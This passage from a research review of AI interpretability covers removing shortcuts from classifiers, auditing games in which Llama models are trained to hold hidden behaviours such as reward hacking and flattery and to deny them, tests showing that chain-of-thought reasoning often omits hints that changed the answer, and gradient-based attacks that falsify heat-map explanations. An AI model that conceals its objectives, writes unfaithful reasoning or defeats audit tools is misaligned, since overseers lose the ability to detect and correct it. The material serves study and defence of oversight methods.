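The same paper describes SHIFT, a procedure for removing a shortcut from a text classifier. The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All of the professors in the training data were men and all of the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then did the following:

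1. A program estimated how much the classifier's confidence in the right label would change if each feature's strength were zero. An exact answer takes a separate run for every feature, so the program used gradients at ten points between the actual strength and zero, much as integrated gradients does.
2. It kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
3. The researchers inspected each one, looking at the texts that activated it and at the words whose probability changed most without it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the task, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
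4. The program set those 55 to zero. In a second version, the team then retrained the classifier on the same data.

The table gives accuracies in per cent on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows the percentage of outputs that match the person's gender, which would be 50% for a perfect classifier of professions.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
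|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features off, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

We can calculate the accuracy on people who don't fit the stereotype from the first two columns. Let $a$ be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Profession accuracy is $(a + b)/2$ and gender accuracy is $(a + 1 - b)/2$. For the original classifier, this gives $a \approx 99\%$ and $b \approx 25\%$. SHIFT raises $b$ to about 85%, and retraining raises it to 91%, close to what balanced training data would achieve.

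Choosing features by human judgement even gave better results on the worst group than having a program pick 55 features using the balanced labels. The researchers tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

SHIFT, the method Marks and colleagues present, doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, but the people who judged the features did know it, because they had built gender into the data themselves. Gender is also an easy case, since it shows up in pronouns and names. Marks and colleagues didn't compare SHIFT with the simplest alternative, which is to delete words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies and retrain, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with suspicious words in newsgroup posts. SHIFT would have a clearer advantage if no list of words could capture the unwanted signal.

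### Do the features stay the same?

A feature's label is only useful if similar texts activate similar features. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma and Llama models by changing a single token (a word or part of one). In most scenarios, a well-chosen change substantially altered which features were active but had little effect on the language model's own activations, which suggests the fragility lies largely in the autoencoder. Li and colleagues conclude that, without further processing, the features may be unsuitable for monitoring models. They used a program to search for damaging changes, so the result describes the worst case and doesn't measure how much an ordinary typo matters.

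Features can also depend on the training run. A second autoencoder trained on the same activations from a different random start may lack some of the first one's features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that statistics from a single run can predict which features are stable, and that a predictor developed on one small model also worked on a model from another family. An auditor could use such a predictor to decide which features deserve attention.

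### Audits of models with planted behaviour

SHIFT starts from a known task, so a person can judge whether each feature is relevant to that task. Someone auditing a chatbot has no single task to judge features against, and the problem could be anything. Researchers study this situation with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group has to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), also led by Marks, the planted behaviour was a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores. The model was also trained to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four human teams found it. This shows that a blind audit can succeed, but with only four teams, we can't separate the skill of the people from the value of their tools.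 People also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

AuditBench therefore replaces the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or criticising specific laws on AI. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method, which makes $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

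The investigator questions a model and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. With only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model.

One of those tools, a sparse autoencoder, provided little benefit on any type of model. It listed the strongest features on 50 general questions, after a filter had removed lists with no common theme. Another tool steered the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, and success fell to 22.3%. The steered models often described faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false confessions.

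The three best tools needed no access to the target model's internals. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and collected the target's answers. Asking the target to continue plain text outside a conversation raised success to 58.0%, asking it to write the user's next message gave 53.2%, and writing the start of its reply gave 51.6%. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, so much of the gain came from trying a wide range of prompts.

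Autoencoders did help in particular cases. With chat alone, the investigator found the bias against AI regulation in one of the models trained on documents in only 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the investigator saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about these subjects, and found the bias in 8 runs. But two of the prompting tools each led the investigator to the bias in 15 runs.

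Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The features pointed to competitive programming. The investigator asked general questions about coding and never worked out what was wrong.

None of the tools that read or alter internals helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The trigger may have been missing again. If none of the 50 questions came from someone at Anthropic, the relevant features were probably inactive. Asking the model to write user messages worked because it wrote messages from users who claimed to be from Anthropic. This gave the investigator the idea to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

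The benchmark is fairly strong evidence for trying simple methods first, but weaker evidence that examining model internals is unnecessary. The tool that has a model continue plain text succeeded in over 80% of runs on models whose behaviour came from training on documents, but it had a natural advantage there because continuing text resembles that training. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

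Sheshadri and colleagues also cite two studies that favour access to a model's internals. Minder and colleagues found that an agent that compared a model's activations before and after extra training identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that only questioned the model. Taylor and colleagues found that auditors without access to internals failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

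AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the investigator knows this and can get nine of its ten guesses wrong and still succeed. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence of how an audit would perform on a model that may have nothing to find.

### Does written reasoning admit what influenced the answer?

The other kind of explanation is the step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, that many language models write before they answer. Reading it requires no special tools. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning to write this reasoning at length. The text is highly plausible because it looks like a complete account of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be faithful.

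*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the usual test, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives a clear example. Asked which culture built temple mounds, a model correctly answers Mississippian. When the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches to Hohokam. Nothing else in the question has changed, so this hint presumably caused the switch. The researchers then read the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint. In one response, the model writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but defers to the professor. In another, it claims that the Hohokam were known for temple mounds and never mentions the professor.

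One way to test a language model's explanations is to give it a hint and, when it switches its answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Turpin and colleagues found that older models such as GPT-3.5 invented justifications and left the hint out. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Chua and Evans found that three reasoning models acknowledged it in 47 to 68% of switched answers, compared with at most 13% for models without reasoning training. DeepSeek's reasoning model acknowledged it 59% of the time, and its model without that training 7%. The reasoning models acknowledged other hints less often. They mentioned a black square beside the suggested option 17 to 35% of the time, and almost never mentioned a user asking "Are you sure?"

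Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers 1 to 5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the hint, compared with 10 to 30% of the time with most hints. When a model switches by chance, there is no influence to report, so the test slightly overstates how often models leave out a hint's influence.

Chua and Evans suspected that ordinary training discourages models from disclosing that a hint changed their answers. Developers often train chatbots to produce responses that score highly with a reward model, which scores whole responses and cannot detect whether a hint changed the answer. Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that companies use, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses. It strongly preferred those that concealed the hint. If real reward models behave similarly, training favors plausible reasoning over faithful reasoning.

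### Recent measurements and the choice of judge

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran the test in 2025 with six types of hint, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. These models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate.

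DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time. Its three scores, 39%, 59% and 74.8%, come from different hints, wording and judges. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, which may have made them easier to mention.

To see how much the judge matters, Young scored the same answers in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, and three other language models voted on the rest. These are the percentages of switched answers that each method counted as acknowledging the hint:

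| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Answer expected by the automatic grader | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Young concludes from the first column that models are least open about social pressure, but in the second column the professor's opinion has the highest rate. A model can mention the professor and then argue for the suggested answer on other grounds. The keyword search will accept this, but a stricter judge may not. Young did not check either method against human labels, so it is hard to say which column is more accurate.

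A user who sees only the final reply would also miss much of what the reasoning reveals. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

More recent models don't necessarily do better when the hint comes from somewhere other than the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for opinions on matters such as a local vote on resettling refugees, and included information about the user's political or ethical leanings. This information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

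They counted an acknowledgement only if the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models acknowledged this less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A second judge gave higher rates for every model, but the pattern was the same. Telling the models to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap for only seven of them.

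This design makes it harder to tell whether the hint affected a particular answer. Each scenario comes with hints for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would agree with the hint half of the time. Models actually agreed with it 43 to 58% of the time. Gema and colleagues removed the most obvious coincidences by excluding questions on which a model took a firm position without any hint, but some of the remaining answers may still match the hint by coincidence. If tool results sway models less often, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matching answers in those cases and exaggerate the gap.

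### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation can be accurate but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for false ones. They ran the test on three small models and found, as others had, that the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings, more than a fifth of the answers changed, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

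They also drew many responses to each question. If $n$ responses switched to the suggested answer and $c$ of them mentioned the hint, the chance that a random $k$ of them include at least one mention is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

For a small Gemma model given the professor's opinion, this rose to about 0.9 with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, because a model that hid the influence would not start mentioning it. But even infrequent mentions can produce such a high figure. If every response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention with probability $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. For the black squares and the metadata, extra responses hardly increased the figure.

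Their distinction is sound, and it means that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false. But a report that describes the lesion accurately and leaves out the hospital tag still omits the shortcut a reader is looking for. To find shortcuts, it helps to sample several responses and read all of them.

In all of these tests, the influence is a piece of text that the model could quote. But nothing in the prompt identifies a shortcut learned in training. Young reports a finding by Chen and colleagues that is closer to this case. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

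### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test explanations in a way that also covers criteria the model brought with it. Suppose a model decides that a patient probably has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees this answer and has to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are its accuracies in the two cases, the score is

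$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Going from 70% to 79%, for example, gives $0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3$.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. The explanations helped for all 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with scores from 11 to 37%. Any sensible account of the case might provide part of this benefit, so the researchers also tried explanations by other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore seems to contain some information that an outsider can't guess. The cases were simple yes-or-no questions about a handful of attributes, so longer tasks may give different results.

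Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

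Readers of the first explanation would not have suspected that gender mattered, and it took an intervention test to show that it did. Such cases were not the main source of error, though. On an income prediction task, explanations misled more often when education or occupation differed between the two cases, but not when sex or race did.

Buyers of current models will struggle to find faithfulness figures in the developers' own documents. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety framework reports.

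## How can a small change to the input alter the explanation but not the prediction?

In most of the failures described so far, nobody was trying to make the explanation fail. Someone who can edit the input can do it deliberately. In a prediction-preserving attack, the attacker starts from an input $x$ and looks for another input $x'$ that meets three conditions:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \approx f(x), \qquad \phi(x') \text{ far from } \phi(x).$$

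Here $f$ is the model, $\phi(x)$ is the list of attribution scores for $x$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the edit to a size people won't notice. The model stays the same.

A vendor could use such an edit to move the bright spot on an X-ray's heat map from the hospital tag to the lung. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, instead imagine an attacker who moves the highlight away from the diseased part of the lung. The model still correctly predicts pneumonia, but the radiologist starts to doubt the diagnosis.

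The attacker has to edit the image before anyone computes its explanation. Auditors who use their own test images are therefore safe from this attack, though not from a vendor who has altered the model.

### Choosing the heat map in advance

Baniecki and Biecek credit the first attack on explanations to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who published *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* in 2019. Their program repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that changes the explanation most:

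$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x_i)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the explanation has moved and $\alpha$ is the step size. The edit has to stay within the limit $\varepsilon$, and the predicted class has to stay the same. A similar procedure worked against influence functions. The attacker gets a different explanation this way but has no control over what it shows.

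Dombrowski and colleagues added that control. They pick a target map $\phi^t$ and use gradient descent to find the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi^t \rVert^2 + \gamma \,\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert^2 .$$

The first term moves the heat map towards the target. The second keeps the model's output the same, including the probabilities of the classes it did not choose. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. In one demonstration, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated", and the heat map displayed them.

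Gradient descent runs into a problem when the explanation is itself a gradient. The attacker needs to know how that gradient changes as the image changes, which is a second derivative. Many image networks consist of rectified linear units, which output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. The slope of such a unit is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kink. The attacker's computation therefore returns 0 and doesn't show which way to change the image.

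The researchers therefore ran the attack on a copy of the network in which a smooth function, softplus, replaces each rectified linear unit:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

For large $\beta$ this nearly equals $\max(0, z)$, but it bends gradually and has a usable second derivative. Once the program had found an image, they tested that image on the original network.

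They attacked six attribution methods, among them the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. They tested each method on the VGG-16 network with 100 random ImageNet pictures. They edited each picture to make its heat map match that of another random picture, so a picture of a dog might be edited to produce the heat map of a cat. The new maps closely resembled their targets, and the edited pictures looked like the originals. Every picture kept its predicted class, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. Attacks on the plain gradient gave comparable results for three other network designs.

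### Why the gradient can turn while the output stays put

A model with two inputs, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, shows how this can happen. At $(1.00, 0.99)$, the output is 1.00 and only feature 1 affects it, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.99, 1.00)$, the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Changing each feature by 0.01 leaves the prediction the same but shifts the entire attribution from feature 1 to feature 2.

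This model is a very small neural network, since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ uses one rectified linear unit. With softplus in its place, the gradient for feature 1 becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (x_1 - x_2)}},$$

and feature 2 gets the rest, so that the two add up to 1. At $\beta = 1$, feature 1 has a share of 0.5025 at the first point and 0.4975 at the second, and the flip has vanished.

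Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the gradient can turn. Think of a hiking map, where contour lines join points of equal height and the steepest way up is always at right angles to the contour. Someone who walks along a straight contour keeps the same uphill direction, while on a hairpin bend it swings round within a few steps. A network's inputs also form surfaces of equal output, and the gradient is at right angles to them. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$, scaled to length 1. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $q$ with the same output, and a network built with softplus,

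$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, q) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, q).$$

Here $d(p,q)$ is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $q$ along which the output is constant, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the maximum curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The proof assumes that the part of the surface inside the neighbourhood is connected and that the gradient's length never falls below some positive number.

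We can calculate both sides for the two-input model. The curvature is greatest where the two features are equal, at about $0.71\,\beta$.

| Smoothing | Feature 1's share, first point | Feature 1's share, second point | Change in direction | Limit (curvature × distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | none |
| β = 1000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.41 | 13.4 |
| β = 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
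| β = 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With strong smoothing, the limit nearly equals the change that occurs. At $\beta = 1000$ the limit is useless because it exceeds 2, the most that two arrows of length 1 can differ. Without smoothing, the contour has a sharp corner where the curvature is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit.

The distance in the formula can also be large for two pictures that are nearly identical pixel by pixel, because it is measured along the surface, which may wind between them. Their explanations can then be very different even where the curvature is moderate.

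The theorem only limits how much an explanation can change. It doesn't prove that a given network is easy to attack, and it doesn't strictly apply to the networks in the experiments, which used rectified linear units. The evidence that curvature matters in practice is experimental. When Dombrowski and colleagues recomputed the explanations of manipulated pictures with lower and lower values of $\beta$, the original heat maps reappeared. This happened with all six explanation methods, although the theorem covers only the gradient.

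### Attackers who know less

The attacks so far need the network's gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe one that needs only the predictions and explanations that a system returns, along with a collection of other pictures:

1. The attacker looks up the model's second choice for the picture. For a dog, this might be "cat".
2. From the cat pictures, the attacker takes the one that the model is most confident about.
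3. The system's explanation of the cat picture shows which of its pixel values matter most. The attacker keeps a share $k$ of them.
4. At those positions, the attacker mixes a little of the cat into the dog, $(1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the cat picture, and leaves the other positions alone.

Nothing has to be repeated or optimised. Pesce and colleagues tried this on two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer called ViT-B16. They measured the total difference between the old and the new explanation as a percentage of the old one, and compared the attack with random noise. These are the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, at $\alpha = 0.06$:

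| Network | Share $k$ | Change in explanation: attack, noise (%) | Change in confidence: attack, noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 17.8, 21.8 | 0.8, 0.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 52.8, 49.9 | 2.3, 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 79.5, 66.0 | 4.5, 1.8 |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 45.4, 21.6 | 0.8, 0.1 |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 109.3, 56.3 | 2.4, 0.5 |
| ViT-B16 | 40% | 144.3, 82.1 | 4.3, 0.9 |

On the transformer, the attack changes the explanation about twice as much as noise does. On ResNet-18 it has little or no advantage, and at the smallest $k$ noise changes the explanation more. Noise also disturbs the prediction less than the attack does in every row. Random noise alone changes ResNet-18's explanations by about half, which is more striking than the attack's effect.

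It's hard to say what a change of 50% would mean to a person, because the measure adds up differences pixel by pixel. If the bright specks on a dog only shift position within the dog, the total can be large even though the map still highlights the dog.

Babadi and Karimipour's attack, X-Shift, alters heat maps for CLIP, a model that represents words and images as vectors in the same space. The heat maps it targets don't use gradients. CLIP divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each, and the map shows how similar each patch's vector is to the vector of a word such as "bench". X-Shift adjusts the pixels until some patches resemble a different word, while another term in its loss keeps the overall label the same. In the paper's main example, CLIP still predicts "bench", but the heat map now highlights the background.

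Across three versions of CLIP and three data sets, the attack changed the class probabilities by at most 0.004. To measure how much the maps changed, the researchers compared the most highlighted patches before and after the attack, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55 on ImageNet, and between 0.73 and 0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. Even at an overlap of 0.45, two sets of equal size still share 62% of their patches.

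The paper calls the attack grey-box and says it needs no access to the model's parameters, but each step of the algorithm uses the model's gradient. In practice, the attacker needs a copy of the model, which is easy to get because CLIP's weights are public. Edits computed on one version of CLIP also had a moderate effect on other versions.

These maps may be easy to change without changing the prediction, because the two come from different parts of the network's output. CLIP chooses the label by comparing words with a single vector for the whole image, and it doesn't use the patch vectors directly in that comparison. An attacker can therefore change the patch vectors as long as the whole-image vector stays roughly the same. A gradient, by contrast, describes the same function that makes the prediction.

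### Changing the prediction and keeping the explanation

An attack that changes a model's prediction but preserves its explanation could lead a clinician to accept a wrong diagnosis after checking the highlighted part of a heartbeat. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang et al., 2020) presents such an attack, ADV², for image classifiers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, extended the idea to time series such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). An ordinary adversarial attack changes nearly every time point slightly, and each changed point can pick up a little attribution. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, this stray attribution grows with the number of points outside the region the explanation should highlight. The explanation then looks smeared, which could alert someone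 to the attack.

The TSEF program avoids this by editing only a few connected stretches of the signal. It first searches for the stretches that most affect both the prediction and the explanation. It then strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within them, so the edit looks like a slightly different rhythm or trend instead of scattered noise. It can change each value by at most a tenth of the signal's range. The attacker needs full knowledge of both the classifier and the explanation method.

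The table shows results for TimeX++, an explanation method for time series. Success is the share of signals that received the false label the attacker wanted. Match measures how well the explanation identifies the reference region, and equals 1 if every point inside the region ranks above every point outside it. LowVar is a synthetic data set.

| Attack | LowVar: success, match | ECG: success, match |
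|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 0.846, 0.258 | 0.946, 0.639 |
| ADV², adapted | 0.795, 0.617 | 0.935, 0.705 |
| TSEF | 0.848, 0.845 | 0.951, 0.713 |
| Random noise | 0.014, 0.786 | 0.093, 0.636 |

On LowVar, someone monitoring the explanations would have a fair chance of noticing the ordinary attack, because it badly distorts them, but almost no chance of noticing TSEF. Wang and colleagues conclude that a stable explanation is not evidence of a stable decision.

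The ECG column also supports them, though they don't dwell on it. The ordinary attack made no attempt to protect the explanation, but it scored 0.639, about the same as random noise that rarely changed the prediction. So on these signals, the explanation barely changes when an attacker flips the diagnosis. A monitor that relied on it would probably miss even an attacker who knew nothing about explanation methods.

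### Defences and their costs

The defence that needs the least computation, β-smoothing, follows from the curvature theorem. The original model still makes the predictions, but the explanation comes from a copy with softplus units and a small $\beta$, around 1. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested attacks that targeted the smoothed explanation directly, with the attacker aware of the smoothing. These attacks worked much less well, but sometimes still had an effect. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it needs a separate pass through the network for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50, while β-smoothing needs only one. For a network with a single layer, the researchers prove that SmoothGrad with a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the softplus gradient.

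However, a smoothed explanation describes a different function from the one that makes the predictions. In the two-input example, the model outputs 1.00 at both points, but its copy with $\beta = 1$ outputs 1.69. The explanation is stable because it comes from this smoother copy.

There are signs that this matters in real networks. Dombrowski and colleagues note that gradient maps at low $\beta$ come to resemble those of guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. In tests by Sun and colleagues, guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on a planted artefact, so an auditor looking for shortcuts would not want gradient maps to become more like it.

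Another defence is to average the maps of several methods. Baniecki and Biecek show an example in which an attacker manipulates a guided backpropagation map, while the mean of three alternative methods changes much less. But that attacker targeted only one method. If all the methods in the average are differentiable, so is the average, and an attacker who knows about it can include it directly in the loss. The average is also harder to interpret, since it mixes scores that measure different things.

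Developers can also train the network to have stable explanations by adding a penalty for unstable ones to the training loss. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate over whether to repair the explanation methods or the models. Retraining produces a new model, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to judge the one already in use.

None of these defences comes with a guarantee against a cleverer attacker. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, offer one for explanation-preserving attacks, but only for a particular kind of classifier. The classifier hides most of a text's words at random, labels what is left, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote. The score of word $i$ is

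$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\, P\big(\text{vote for the predicted label} \mid \text{word } i \text{ is visible}\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of words. The scores add up to the predicted label's share of the vote.

The guarantee holds because changing a word can only affect the votes in which that word is visible. Suppose a review has 100 words, with 20 visible in each vote, and 55% of the votes are "positive" and 45% "negative". To reach a tie, an attacker who changes one word must switch 5% of the votes. These must all come from the 20% of votes in which that word is visible, so the "negative" share among those votes has to rise by 25 percentage points. Among the votes in which any other given word is visible, the share rises by only about 5 points on average. The changed word therefore moves up the ranking for the new label, and the attacker can't prevent this without giving up the attack.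 If the original vote had been 95 to 5, changing one word could not have changed the result.

From this, Wang and Jia prove that if the prediction flips, at least a certain number of the altered words must appear among the top-scoring ones. This minimum falls as the attacker alters more words and rises as the explanation lists more. Because the program estimates the votes from samples, the guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

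They also tested the method on an actual backdoor in a classifier of film reviews. The five highest-scoring words contained 89% of the trigger words, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they computed the Shapley values for the underlying classifier. Computing them for the voting classifier would have taken too long.

The explanation adds only about 0.03 seconds to a prediction because it reuses votes the classifier has already collected. Collecting those votes takes most of the computation, since the classifier runs 1,000 times for each text by default and 10,000 times in the experiments on the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that leave the prediction unchanged. According to Wang and Jia, earlier guarantees mostly cover those attacks. They cite, among others, a 2025 paper by Anani and colleagues on certified explanations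 for single pixels.

### Whose instability is it?

If a tiny edit to the input changes the explanation but not the prediction, the explanation method may be at fault, or the explanation may correctly reflect a change in how the model reaches that prediction. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Ghorbani et al. attributed the vulnerability to the network itself.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests can't separate the two. Those tests compare the explanations of inputs that look alike to people, but inputs that look alike may not be alike for the model. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the copies of a picture. An explanation that stayed the same through that would be wrong. They propose comparing only inputs that are close together and also receive nearly the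 same score $F$ for the predicted class:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad \lvert F(x') - F(x) \rvert \le \delta .$$

The researchers measure a method's robustness as the average difference between its explanations over such inputs, where a lower average means a more robust method. They train a separate generative network for each picture to produce these inputs.

Kiourti and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. An older measure ranked the methods differently on the good and the bad network. For example, it ranked integrated gradients last on the good photograph classifier and fourth on the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both networks, which they take as a sign that it evaluates the method rather than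 the model.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because an edge detector ignores the model and so would get much the same robustness score on every network, and probably a good one. Their own results point to this danger. SmoothGrad came second in robustness but last in fidelity, while integrated gradients had low robustness and higher fidelity. They measure fidelity by removing groups of pixels and checking whether the output falls more for groups with higher attribution scores.

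"Nearly the same score" is also a loose requirement in their experiments, which allow a difference of 5 in $F$. Here $F$ is a logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a fall of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 150.

By their definition, the gradient is unstable in the two-input example, because the points $(1.00, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.00)$ are close together and have identical outputs. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is also unstable, because the larger feature sets the maximum along the whole path and receives all the credit. Shapley values with the same baseline change only from 0.505 and 0.495 at the first point to 0.495 and 0.505 at the second. The model is the same in each case, so its sharp corner can't fully explain the flip.

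The gradient correctly measures how the output responds to small changes in each feature. At the first point, a small increase in feature 1 raises the output, and a small increase in feature 2 does not. But this doesn't mean the model depends on feature 1 alone, because an intervention test that sets feature 1 to zero lowers the output only from 1.00 to 0.99.

In other models, though, the changed explanation would be correct. Suppose that an X-ray model contains a lesion detector and a tag detector and outputs whichever value is larger. A scan shows both a lesion and a tag, but at first only the lesion detector responds. An invisible edit then switches the lesion detector off and the tag detector on. The output is 1 before and after, and the input has hardly changed, so under Kiourti and colleagues' definition, any difference between the explanations would be the explanation method's fault.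 Yet a faithful heat map must move from the lesion to the tag. Blacking out the lesion would confirm this, because it lowers the output to 0 before the edit but has no effect afterward.

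## Can a model's owner hide discrimination from an auditor who can only query it?

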